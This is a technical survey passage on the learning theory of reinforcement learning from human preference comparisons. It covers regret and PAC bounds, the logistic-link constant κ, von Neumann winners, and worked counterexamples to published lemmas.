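This bound has no explicit κ, but it depends on κ through d_T if the answers follow a logistic link. For rewards linear in d features, the bound on d_T grows with the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes. That ratio is κ/4, so the regret bound has a factor of κ/4, which is about 5,500 for reward differences of up to 10.

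The bound is close to the best possible if the win probabilities themselves are linear in known features. Chen and colleagues prove this using a problem in which the learner sees only success or failure after each episode. Given two episodes, the learner can produce an artificial comparison by preferring the successful one and flipping a coin if both succeed or both fail. If the chances of success are g₁ and g₂, the first episode wins with probability (1 + g₁ − g₂)/2. Any preference-based learner can therefore solve the success-or-failure problem, so lower bounds for that problem also apply to learning from preferences. These lower bounds leave a gap of only √H in the transition term. PbOP is computationally inefficient, however, because it has to search over policies that depend on the whole history.

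Wang and colleagues give an efficient method for preferences that depend only on the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is once a robot has finished. They run two copies of a learner that has low regret even if an adversary changes the rewards between episodes. After each pair of episodes, the copy whose final state the person prefers receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. With finite numbers of states and actions, the method finds an ε-approximate von Neumann winner using on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons. For 20 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 10 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound has no factor of κ because the method never converts an answer into a reward difference.

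*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one copy of the learner is enough, because the game is symmetric and two identical learners would always make the same moves. Its algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several trajectories from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each with its win rate. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy using these rewards.

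When the algorithm is given the exact win rates, the mixture of its policies from T updates is provably within 8H√(log A/T) of a von Neumann winner, where H is the number of steps, A is the number of actions, and preferences run from −1 to 1. With 2 actions and 5 steps, this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after about 111,000 updates. If one policy beats all others by a clear margin, the error shrinks faster, like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

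### From one unit to the other

With a linear link, the lost win probability is the lost reward times the slope of the link, so the two units differ only by a constant factor. Averaging over random trajectories doesn't change this.

With a logistic link σ and deterministic transitions, a bound on lost reward still implies a bound on lost win probability, and vice versa. The best policy then always produces a trajectory with the highest possible reward. A trajectory whose reward is lower by x loses σ(x) − 1/2 in win probability, which is at most x/4 because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. Conversely, σ flattens as x grows, so the lost reward is at most D/(σ(D) − 1/2) times the lost win probability, where D is the largest possible reward difference.

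| Largest reward difference D | Factor D/(σ(D) − 1/2) | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10.1 | about 150 |
| 10 | 20.0 | about 22,000 |

For large D the factor is close to 2D, which is far below κ. When D = 10, a learner that loses 0.01 in win probability against the best policy therefore has a gap of at most about 0.2. Multiplying by κ instead would give a useless bound of 220.

The factor for converting a difference in the chance of winning into a difference in reward rises towards κ when the learner is compared with a much worse opponent. Suppose the opponent's answer has a reward of 0, the learner's answer 10 and the best possible answer 11. The learner's answer and the best answer differ by only 0.00003 in their chances of beating the opponent, so converting that into the one-unit difference in reward takes a factor of about 35,000. If the opponent's answer had a reward of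 10 instead, the best answer would have a 73% chance of winning and the learner's 50%, and the factor would be 4.3.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* uses this observation in SE-POPO, an algorithm for single-step problems. A lemma in the paper shows that if an answer's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, the gap between its reward and the best answer's is at most 20·R_max times the gap between their probabilities of beating that opponent. Here R_max is the range of possible rewards. SE-POPO trains a policy against a fixed opponent, then replaces the opponent with that policy. Its sample complexity grows polynomially with R_max, whereas the bounds for earlier algorithms grow exponentially.

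With random transitions and a nonlinear link, there may be no constant that converts a bound on regret in win probability into a bound on regret in reward. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people prefer the first of three outcomes to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80%, and the first to the third about 90%. Action a leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, while b always leads to the second. Action a beats b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5%. But under the logistic link the rewards of the three outcomes are 0.847, 0 and −1.386, so a has a value of about −0.024 and b has a value of 0. Choosing a therefore gives zero regret in win probability but a regret of about 0.024 in reward, and no multiple of the first can bound the second.

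Swamy and colleagues overlook this when they say that the von Neumann winner is the best policy for the underlying reward whenever a reward function explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues add the condition that transitions are deterministic. Some condition like this is needed because, in the example with policies 1 and 2, a reward function explains every answer, yet the winner is policy 2, which is not the best policy for that reward.

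Xu and colleagues rule out these cases by assumption. Their analysis of PEPS assumes that the better of two policies wins a comparison with probability at least 1/2 plus a constant C₀ times the difference in value. The policy with the highest value is then also the winner, and the lost reward is at most the lost win probability divided by C₀. However, a small loss in reward can still come with a large loss in win probability. For example, if transitions are deterministic, answers are noiseless and no reward difference exceeds 1, C₀ can be 1/2, but a policy whose value is only 0.001 below the best still loses every comparison with the best policy.

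The assumption holds if the Bradley-Terry model describes comparisons between policies. The example with actions a and b shows that it can fail when the model describes comparisons between trajectories, which are what people are usually asked to compare.

### Turning answers back into rewards

Random transitions are less of a problem if the learner knows the link function and converts each trajectory's win probability into a relative reward before averaging. An error of η in the win probability becomes an error of at most κη in the relative reward. The error in an average cannot exceed the largest error in the rewards being averaged, so the values are also accurate to within κη.

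The Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms run on comparisons. It first records one trajectory, τ₀, from a random policy. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all reward functions that fit the earlier answers roughly agree on R(τ) − R(τ₀). If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference through the link function, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

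The algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, but it needs no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on the number of episodes. With finite numbers of states and actions, and people comparing single steps, Wang and colleagues obtain H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For S = 20 states, A = 2 actions, H = 5 steps, κ = 5 and ε = 0.5, with each step earning up to 1, the formulas give 20,000 episodes and 4 million comparisons. The episode count supports their conclusion that preferences need not make learning much harder, but paying annotators for that many comparisons could be expensive.

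P2R also keeps the same opponent throughout, and because a random policy produces that opponent, it may well be a poor one. According to SE-POPO's analysis, this arrangement makes the bound depend heavily on κ. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the slope near the relevant reward differences could replace the worst-case slope in their bound.

### The case for each unit

Hidden reward gives the learner one consistent target. Every policy has a value, so the ranking of policies cannot contain cycles. The size of a loss also counts, which matters when disasters are rare. For example, a treatment that is slightly better for nine patients in ten but kills the tenth would win 90% of noiseless comparisons between single patients, even though the deaths outweigh the small benefits.

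This target depends on the assumptions that define it. Wang and colleagues construct a second link function for their three outcomes that predicts the same answers as the logistic one. Under this second link, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.3, and a is better than b by 0.005. Even someone who knew every win probability perfectly could not tell which action has the higher value without knowing the link. (The printed proof swaps the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39, which would make b better under both links.) Noiseless answers cause the same difficulty even when the link is known, because they reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Win probability avoids the problem because it depends only on the answers.

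It also allows for preferences that form cycles. Psychologists have observed such cycles in individuals, and a group can have them even if each member's preferences are consistent. Swamy and colleagues simulated three groups with conflicting preferences over three options. SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a learner with a reward model settled on a single option.

Their argument about fairness is weaker. They worry that if half of all raters prefer one option and half the other, a reward model will favour one by accident and leave half the raters unhappy. But in that case every policy is a von Neumann winner, including one that always picks the same option.

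In simulated control tasks, SPO matched or beat the learner with a reward model when the higher-reward trajectory always won the comparison. When the researchers flipped some answers at random, SPO did noticeably worse in some environments. A reward model removes some of this noise by averaging over many answers, which is a practical reason to use one even for someone who doubts that people have a hidden reward.

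When users disagree, aiming for win probability can yield more hidden reward than fitting a reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study single-step problems in which each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to the logistic link, applied to β times the difference in utility. They measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. For large β and no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, the von Neumann winner has a distortion of about β/2, while fitting a single reward model has a distortion of at least about β. If each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.

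The example with policies 1 and 2 also describes such a crowd. Suppose 10% of users get a utility of 1 from the first option and the rest get nothing, while the second option gives everyone 0.01. With β = 100, the first option wins 34% of comparisons, so both methods choose the second and achieve a tenth of the highest possible average utility. If all users had the same utilities, a Bradley-Terry model could recover them up to a constant from enough comparisons of each pair, and Gölz and colleagues note that the distortion would then be 1.

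## Does a regret bound already give a nearly optimal policy

A learner with low regret has mostly played good policies, but it can't identify which ones because it never observes their values. A policy for later use must therefore be extracted from the policies played. How much data that takes depends mainly on whether the final policy may be a random mixture of them.

### Mixing the policies

Suppose a learner has played the policies π₁, …, π_K. The uniform mixture picks one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its value is the average of their values, so its gap is their average gap, Regret(K)/K. If the regret is at most C√K, the mixture's gap is at most C/√K, which falls to ε once

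K ≥ C²/ε².

With C = 10, this takes 10,000 episodes for ε = 0.1 and 1,000,000 for ε = 0.01. If the regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so does the bound on the gap, which gives the mixture a PAC guarantee.

*√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2020) justifies this conversion by noting that the value is linear in the policy. This holds only if averaging policies means picking one at random and following it for the whole episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, and going left twice or right twice earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Choosing "always left" or "always right" at random before the episode has a value of 1, but flipping a coin at each step has a value of 1/2.

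The mixture works equally well for a learner that sees only comparisons, because building it doesn't require knowing any policy's value or collecting more comparisons. A learner that plays two policies in each of T rounds mixes all 2T policies. The mixture's gap is the dueling regret divided by T if the regret averages the two policies' gaps in each round, and half that if it adds them. The analysis of OPRIDE uses the same step.

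The conversion also affects the tradeoff between regret and questions that Wu and Sun found. Their learner can have regret of order T^(1−β) with T^(2β) questions, so the mixture's gap is of order T^(−β). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² questions whatever β is, but the number of rounds is about ε^(−1/β). For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, the learner needs 10,000 questions either way, but 10,000 rounds with β = 1/2 and 100 million with β = 1/4. Someone who cares only about the final policy is better off letting the learner ask in practically every round, because skipping questions adds rounds without reducing the total number of questions.

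If the regret bound is Bayesian, like the one for dueling posterior sampling, the mixture's gap is small on average over the prior but may still be large for a particular problem.

A mixture can also be awkward to use. In the example with ε = 0.01, the designer has to store a million policies, and a hospital or regulator that wants to approve a policy before its first use would have to approve all of them.

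### Drawing a single policy

The designer could instead draw one of the K policies at random and keep it. No gap is negative, so by Markov's inequality the drawn policy has a gap of at most three times the average with probability at least 2/3. Jin and colleagues use this argument to obtain sample complexities of order H⁵SA/ε² and H⁴SA/ε² episodes for their two versions of Q-learning, ignoring logarithmic factors.

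A success rate of two thirds is too low for most purposes. The same argument shows that the drawn policy's gap is at most 1/δ times the average gap with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping that gap below ε with this probability requires an average gap of at most εδ, which takes C²/(ε²δ²) episodes. With C = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 4 million episodes, while the mixture needs 10,000.

For example, a learner might play a policy with a gap of 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. After 10,000 episodes it has played the bad policy 100 times, so its regret is 100 and the mixture's gap is 0.01. A single policy drawn from the mixture has a gap of 1 with probability 1%. Keeping the last policy would be worse, because 10,000 is a square number and so the last policy has a gap of 1. This is why Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needed a separate bound for their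 learner's last policy.

### A lemma that promises too much

Kausik and colleagues state a much stronger result for a single draw. Their Lemma 5 is about a learner that receives numerical scores and whose regret over T episodes is at most R with probability at least 1 − δ. They claim that a policy drawn uniformly from π₁, …, π_T has a gap of at most

R/T + 8B√(log(1/δ)/T)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where B is a bound on the size of the total reward in an episode. If this were right, a designer could make δ very small at almost no cost.

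The learner with 100 bad episodes is a counterexample to the lemma. Take B = 1 and δ = 0.001. The learner's regret after 10,000 episodes is always 100, so the lemma implies that the drawn policy's gap is at most 0.22 with probability at least 99.8%. But the gap is 1 with probability 1%. A smaller δ lowers the failure rate that the lemma allows, but not the share of bad policies in the record.

The mistake is in the first line of the proof, which equates the gap of the drawn policy with its average over all possible draws. That average is the gap of the mixture. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. But the mixture's gap is exactly the regret divided by T, so there is no deviation to bound. (The gaps are not independent either, since the learner chooses each policy in light of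 earlier results.)

Lemma 6 is the version for comparisons. Given a bound R on the averaged dueling regret, it states that the gap is at most R/T + 16B√(log(1/δ)/T) with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Its one-sentence proof repeats the argument of Lemma 5 for the policies in the first position and for those in the second, then combines the two, so it has the same flaw. If in 100 of 10,000 rounds both policies have a gap of 1, the lemma with δ = 0.001 puts the gap of a drawn policy below 0.44 with probability at least 99.6%, but the true chance of drawing a policy with a gap of 1 is again 1%.

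The lemma also describes the draw as coming from π₁, …, π_T, although the learner has played T pairs of policies. Drawing from all 2T policies fits the regret bound best. Drawing only from the first policy in each pair can double the average gap, because those policies may account for all the losses.

Both lemmas become correct if the learner outputs the uniform mixture instead of a single draw. They then hold with probability 1 − δ and don't need the square-root term. With this change, the sample complexities that Kausik and colleagues derive from Lemma 5 also hold. Their optimistic learner needs on the order of (HS²A + d_E·d_C)/ε² episodes with one score per episode, where d_E and d_C again measure the difficulty and size of the class of reward functions. Their dueling regret has the same order as their regret with scores, so a learner with comparisons needs on the order of that many rounds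 too.

### Testing several candidates

A designer who wants high confidence in a single policy can draw several and test them. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for learners with numerical rewards. The learner runs until its average expected regret is of order ε, and the designer draws one policy at random from the run. The designer repeats this on the order of log(1/δ) times, tests every drawn policy and keeps the one that does best.

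Each drawn policy has a chance of less than 1/3 of having a gap more than three times the average, so the chance that every draw does is less than 1.3% for four independent draws and less than 0.05% for seven. If the regret bound holds only in expectation, each draw must come from a separate run, because an unlucky run could consist almost entirely of bad policies. If the bound holds with high probability, all the draws can come from one run.

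Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 10√K with probability 99%, and the goal is ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.05. After 250,000 episodes the average gap is at most 0.02, so at least one of four policies drawn at random from those episodes very probably has a gap of at most 0.06. Playing each of the four for about 7,200 more episodes is enough to estimate its value to within 0.02. The policy with the highest estimate then has a gap of at most 0.06 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.1. This takes about 279,000 episodes in total, far more than the mixture needs but far fewer than the 4 million for a single untested draw.

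Testing policies is harder when the only feedback is comparisons. For example, two deterministic policies in a problem without random transitions might have total rewards of 0.50 and 0.52. A tester who sees rewards can rank them after one episode each. Under the logistic link, the better policy wins 50.5% of comparisons, so a tester who sees only comparisons needs about 27,000 of them to identify it with 95% confidence.

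When transitions are random, the policy with the higher value can lose most comparisons, as in Xu and colleagues' example, so even unlimited comparisons between the candidates can lead to the wrong choice. The tester has to estimate the rewards of individual trajectories and then average them. It can do this by repeating questions about the same trajectory, as P2R does, or by using the reward model that the learner fitted during training, though that model's errors depend on κ and on how well the earlier comparisons cover the candidates.

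Some learners that use comparisons can skip both the tests and the mixture. In Pacchiano and colleagues' method for known transitions, each policy in a round has a gap of at most twice the pair's uncertainty margin. If the margins add up to at most 500 over 10,000 rounds, at least one round has a margin of at most 0.05, so both of its policies have gaps of at most 0.1. The learner can therefore output either policy from the round with the smallest margin, and it can stop as soon as a margin falls below ε/2. This works if all the margins are valid, which happens with high probability. Wu and Sun's learner has no such margins, so it can't choose a policy this way.

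### Exploring first and committing later

Going in the other direction, a designer can turn a PAC algorithm into a low-regret learner by letting it explore, then playing its output policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the algorithm needs c/ε² episodes and no policy has a gap above 1. Leaving aside the small chance that the algorithm fails, the regret over T episodes is at most

c/ε² + εT.

A smaller ε lengthens the exploration but reduces the loss in every later episode. The sum is smallest at ε = (2c/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9·c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For a learner with regret 10√T, the mixture gives c = 100, and the bounds compare as follows.

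| Episodes | Chosen ε | Regret bound, explore then commit | Original bound, 10√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 4,100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.058 | 88,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 0.013 | 1.9 million | 100,000 |

Converting a regret bound into a PAC guarantee and back therefore weakens the bound, by an amount that grows with T. Jin and colleagues give the general rule that a sample complexity of order 1/ε^b leads to regret of order T^(b/(1+b)). For example, an older form of Q-learning that needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples has a regret bound of order T^(4/5).

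Dong and colleagues point out that nobody can improve the T^(2/3) rate while treating the PAC algorithm as a black box, because its guarantee allows it to lose a constant amount in every exploratory episode and to output a policy whose gap is exactly ε. Dann and colleagues confirm this with an algorithm that satisfies a PAC bound of order 1/ε² but has regret of order T^(2/3).

To reach √T regret, Dong and colleagues had to change the exploration in a PAC algorithm called OLIVE. OLIVE keeps a set of candidate value functions and follows the policy of the candidate that predicts the most reward. If that prediction turns out to be wrong, OLIVE finds a step where the candidate's predictions fail and collects trajectories with random actions at that step. It uses these trajectories to check all the remaining candidates at once.

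Random actions add a lot of regret, so the new algorithm, AVE, replaces them with a procedure that gradually drops actions and candidates that do badly. AVE also matches the precision of each check to the error it has just found. If a candidate's predicted value is off by 0.3, AVE needs only on the order of 1/0.3² ≈ 11 trajectories at that stage, however small the final target error is. These changes give regret of order √T for learners with numerical rewards.

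Explore-then-commit does not need numerical rewards. A learner can explore using comparisons with REGIME or the open-ended version of PEPS, both of which need on the order of 1/ε² episodes and comparisons. It then plays the output policy in both positions without requesting more comparisons, and its dueling regret is of order T^(2/3). The fixed-accuracy version of PEPS, whose step count grows like 1/ε³, would give regret of order T^(3/4).

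This simple approach does well when questions are scarce. After N questions the output policy has a gap of order 1/√N, so the regret is of order N + T/√N. The second term is larger when N is below T^(2/3). Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm limited to N questions can guarantee expected regret below order T/√N. In a run of a million rounds with at most 10,000 questions, a better algorithm can therefore improve only the constants and the factors for problem size. Interleaving exploration with good play improves the rate once the learner can ask more questions than that.

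### One guarantee for every ε

Explore-then-commit has high regret because its learner stops improving once it reaches a fixed target ε. Dann and colleagues avoid this with the Uniform-PAC criterion. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is bounded for all ε > 0 simultaneously by a polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem.

A good Uniform-PAC bound implies a good regret bound. Suppose that, for every ε, at most c/ε² episodes have a gap above ε. If the gaps of the first T episodes are sorted from largest to smallest, the k-th gap is at most √(c/k), because otherwise k episodes would have gaps above some ε > √(c/k), and the bound allows fewer than k. Adding up these limits gives regret of at most 2√(cT). With c = 100 and a million episodes, that is 20,000, compared with 88,000 for explore-then-commit.

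It also makes a single randomly drawn policy more likely to be nearly optimal. With c = 100 and ε = 0.1, at most 10,000 episodes have a gap above 0.1, so a policy drawn at random from a run of 200,000 episodes has such a gap with probability at most 5% plus δ, the probability that the bound fails. Reaching the same 5% from a regret bound of 10√K alone requires 4 million episodes.

Dann and colleagues also prove that a regret bound cannot always be converted into a PAC bound. This does not contradict the argument for the mixture, because they use "PAC" for a limit on the number of bad episodes over an infinite run. A learner that plays a bad policy in every square-numbered episode has regret of about √K but makes infinitely many serious mistakes. The argument for the mixture requires only that bad episodes be rare in a finite run.

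Real low-regret algorithms behave somewhat like this learner. To encourage exploration, many of them add a bonus to each action's estimated value, typically of size √(log(T)/n) for an action tried n times in T episodes. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing slowly with T, so the learner always returns to it eventually. The bonus in Dann and colleagues' UBEV algorithm depends on n but not on T, and shrinks roughly like √(log log(n)/n). The bonus of a neglected action then stays fixed, so the learner can abandon the action for good.

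Up to logarithmic factors, UBEV's regret is of order H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), where T is the number of episodes. The first term is within a factor of about √H of the best possible. In simulations with 3 actions, 10 steps and 5 to 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI, a standard algorithm, that differed from UBEV almost only in its bonus.

A learner that permanently abandons an action has, with probability up to δ, abandoned the best one, so its expected regret grows linearly on some problems. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite number of bad episodes for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every problem, even with just two actions and one step per episode.

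Converting a bound on the number of bad episodes into a regret bound only requires sorting the episodes by their gaps, so the conversion also works for learners that receive comparisons. UBEV is harder to adapt because its bonuses are confidence intervals for averages of observed rewards and next-state values. A version for comparisons would need confidence intervals for reward differences estimated through the link function, and these would have to stay valid over an infinite run.

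### The last logarithm

The mixture's sample complexity contains the square of every factor in the regret bound, so even logarithmic factors are worth removing. An extra factor of log K, which is about 14 for a million episodes, means the conversion requires about 190 times as many episodes.

For learners with numerical rewards, the regret over K episodes is at least of order √(H³SAK) on some problems. Until recently, every known upper bound had extra logarithmic factors, such as log K for UCBVI and (log K)³ for EULER, the algorithm inside PEPS. Zamir and colleagues trace such factors to the exploration bonus. Designers usually make it large enough that the learner almost never underestimates the value of the best policy at any state or time, which requires a fixed logarithm in every bonus.

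Their own algorithm uses a logarithm that shrinks as the learner gains experience with an action. Some estimates are then too low, and much of the proof shows that these errors do limited damage as they pass from later steps to earlier ones. The expected regret is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

The first term matches the lower bound up to a constant, which closes the gap for large K. But with 20 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger than the first until K reaches about a trillion. At a million episodes, the second term is about 19 million, although regret cannot exceed 5 million in that time.

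Zamir and colleagues also obtain a PAC guarantee by drawing and testing policies. For small enough ε and moderate δ, the number of episodes is of order H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε², which again matches a known lower bound up to a constant. In the example with 20 states, ε is small enough only below about 0.0013, on a scale where values go up to 5. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound's leading term is about 74,000 episodes, but another term, which doesn't depend on ε, is over 11 billion.

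Zamir and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and must learn only the transitions, so their result doesn't cover a learner that has to infer rewards from comparisons. For such a learner, the logarithm is a minor concern because the conversion also squares the κ in the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, which gives a factor of about 22,000 for reward differences of up to 5.

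## Is it cheaper to explore without regard to losses

In the worst case, a low-regret learner needs about as much data as a learner that ignores its losses. For numerical rewards, both can reach ε-optimality after on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, provided that the low-regret learner may output a mixture of its policies. But a worst-case bound describes only the hardest problem of a given size. The two kinds of learner can differ a great deal under instance-dependent bounds, which also account for features of the particular problem, such as how much worse the second-best action is or how easily the learner can reach a state.

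### A costly action that leads to a rare state

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) describes a two-step problem in which avoiding losses slows learning. The learner first chooses between two actions. The first action earns 1 and usually leads to state s₁, but with probability p it leads to s₂. The second earns nothing and always leads to s₂. Each state offers two final actions, one of which is better by Δ. The best policy takes the first action and then the better final action in whichever state it reaches, so the learner has to find the better final action in s₂ as well, even though the best policy rarely goes there.

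Telling two actions apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits. With Δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 visits to each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that ignores losses can take the action that loses 1 but leads to s₂ until it has seen enough of s₂, and it finishes after 20,000 episodes. A learner that always takes the safe action needs 10,000/p episodes. A learner whose regret is at most 10√K falls in between. It can take the losing action at most 10√K times in K episodes, so it needs enough episodes for 10√K + pK to reach 10,000.

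| p | Ignores losses | Regret at most 10√K | Always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 73,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 382,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 839,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 980,000 | 100 million |

Wagenmaker and colleagues describe the possible advantage as arbitrarily large, which is true against a learner that always plays safe. Against a learner with a regret bound of 10√K, the advantage levels off at a factor of about 50 in this example, because after a million episodes the bound allows 10,000 high-regret actions however small p is. The formal version of their theorem accordingly limits how small p can be for a given Δ and regret bound.

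The example also depends on requiring exactly the best policy. Choosing the wrong final action in s₂ lowers the policy's value by only pΔ, which is 0.0001 for p = 0.01. Anyone who tolerates a larger error can ignore s₂.

A second example is meant to cover ε-optimality. The safe action leads to one of S states, the i-th with probability about 2^(−i), and each state can also be reached directly by another action that incurs a loss. According to Wagenmaker and colleagues, a low-regret learner needs on the order of S/ε episodes for ε as small as 2^(−S), while a learner that explores freely needs a number only polynomial in S.

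The proof does not establish this exponential difference for every low-regret learner. It divides the number of required visits by ε, but not the number of suboptimal actions the regret bound allows. One counterexample is a learner that explores freely for a polynomial number of episodes and then commits to the policy it has found. Its regret is also polynomial in S, up to logarithmic factors. The claim remains plausible for typical optimistic learners, which take a clearly bad action only about log K times.

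The free explorer in these results is an algorithm called MOCA. Like PEPS, it works backwards from the last step and uses EULER with an artificial reward to reach the states it wants to test. It also drops an action as soon as the data show that the action is worse, and it groups states that a single policy can reach with similar probability. If every state has a unique best action, the main term in the number of episodes MOCA needs to find the best policy is proportional to

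the sum over steps h of min over π of max over (s, a) of 1/(w_h(s, a)·Δ_h(s, a)²).

Here π is a policy used for exploring, w_h(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s at step h and takes action a there, and Δ_h(s, a) is the loss from taking a instead of the best action. The maximum is over the suboptimal actions in every state. The formula favours exploration policies that reach every state often enough, regardless of the reward they collect. MOCA's worst-case bound is still close to the best possible, within a factor of about H².

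### Good policies without proof

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) prove in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* that stopping a learner when an instance-dependent regret bound puts its average loss below ε, then mixing its policies, doesn't give a valid sample complexity. The bound may reach that point very early on an easy problem, but the learner isn't told that its problem is easy.

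In one example, the states form a binary tree, and every path through it ends in the same final state. One of the two actions there earns ε on average, and everything else earns nothing. A low-regret learner only has to get the last action right, since earlier choices don't affect the reward. A learner with a PAC guarantee must also rule out rewards elsewhere in the tree, so it has to try each action about 1/ε² times in a large share of the states.

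The expected average regret falls below εδ after a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with S and A. Any PAC algorithm needs at least SA·log(1/(4δ))/(16ε²). With a million states, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published constants give about 3.5 million episodes for the regret and 100 million for the PAC guarantee. (With only 1,000 states, the bound for the regret is the larger of the two, so the difference appears only in very large problems.)

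After 3.5 million episodes, most of the low-regret learner's policies are good, but the learner has collected too little data to confirm this. The worst-case conversion avoids this difficulty because a bound such as C√K depends only on known quantities, so the learner can calculate in advance when to stop.

Playing promising policies can still be an efficient way to explore. Tirinzoni and colleagues also analyze BPI-UCRL, which always plays the policy with the highest plausible value, as many low-regret learners do. It stops once the highest upper bound on any policy's value is within ε of the highest lower bound. When transitions are deterministic and the learner knows this, BPI-UCRL's sample complexity is within a factor of about H³ of the best possible for that problem.

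The trap in the two-step example cannot arise in such problems. A deterministic best policy visits a given state either in every episode or in none, and the learner doesn't have to find the best action in states that policy never visits. Text generation, as Kausik and colleagues model it, has deterministic transitions, because adding a given token to a given text has only one possible result.

### How much one answer reveals

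Both results concern learners that observe numerical rewards. When a learner receives comparisons instead, how much it learns from a trajectory also depends on which other trajectory it is compared with.

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. Suppose two trajectories differ in reward by x, and the person picks the better one with probability p = σ(x). One answer then carries information (dp/dx)²/(p(1 − p)) about x. The slope of the logistic curve is dp/dx = p(1 − p), so the information is simply

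p(1 − p).

The information from one answer, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the difference x is 0 and about 0.0066 when it is 5. After n answers, an estimate of x has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 400 answers at a difference of 0 and about 15,000 at a difference of 5. The constant κ is the reciprocal of the smallest information that an answer about any pair can provide.

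Pairing a good policy with a very bad one can therefore incur a large loss and yield little information. A numerical score for the bad policy would incur the same loss, but it need not be any noisier than a score for a good one. A handful of comparisons is still enough for the learner to see that the bad policy is much worse and discard it. Estimating how much worse takes many more comparisons, and the learner needs that estimate when it has to average over random transitions or predict the rewards of other trajectories.

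Comparing two identical trajectories gives the most information about their reward difference, but the learner gains nothing from it because the difference is already known to be zero. To see this, suppose a trajectory's reward is an unknown weight w times a known feature, the true w is 1, and two trajectories differ by z in that feature. Their reward difference is then also z, and the information about w is z²·p(1 − p).

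| Difference z | Better trajectory wins | Information about the difference | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The most informative pair has a difference of about 2.4, so the learner should compare trajectories that differ clearly, but not so much that the answer is obvious.

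Ignoring losses can still help a learner that receives comparisons. If it needs to determine which of two bad policies is better, it can compare them with each other. If both are 5 below the best policy, this round loses 10 in total, while pairing one of them with the best policy loses only 5. But the direct comparison gives almost 40 times as much information about the difference between the two bad policies. A learner with low dueling regret cannot run many rounds like that.

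### Comparing batches of trajectories

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) present what they believe is the first instance-dependent sample complexity for learning from human preferences. In their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), a person compares two batches of M trajectories. For the analysis, they assume that the person always picks the batch with the higher average reward. BSAD starts at the last step of the episode.

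1. The learner explores without any reward, so that it reaches every state at the current step often enough.
2. In each state, a dueling bandit routine picks an action that may be the best and a strong challenger.
3. The learner collects M trajectories for each of the two actions, following the actions already chosen for later steps.
4. The person compares the two batches.
5. Once every state has an action that beats all the others with high confidence, the learner moves back one step.

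BSAD is close to PEPS, but it moves on from a state as soon as the answers are clear, while PEPS spends a fixed number of episodes on each state. The learner never estimates a reward function. Zhang and colleagues allow the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory, as long as one policy is optimal from every state and step.

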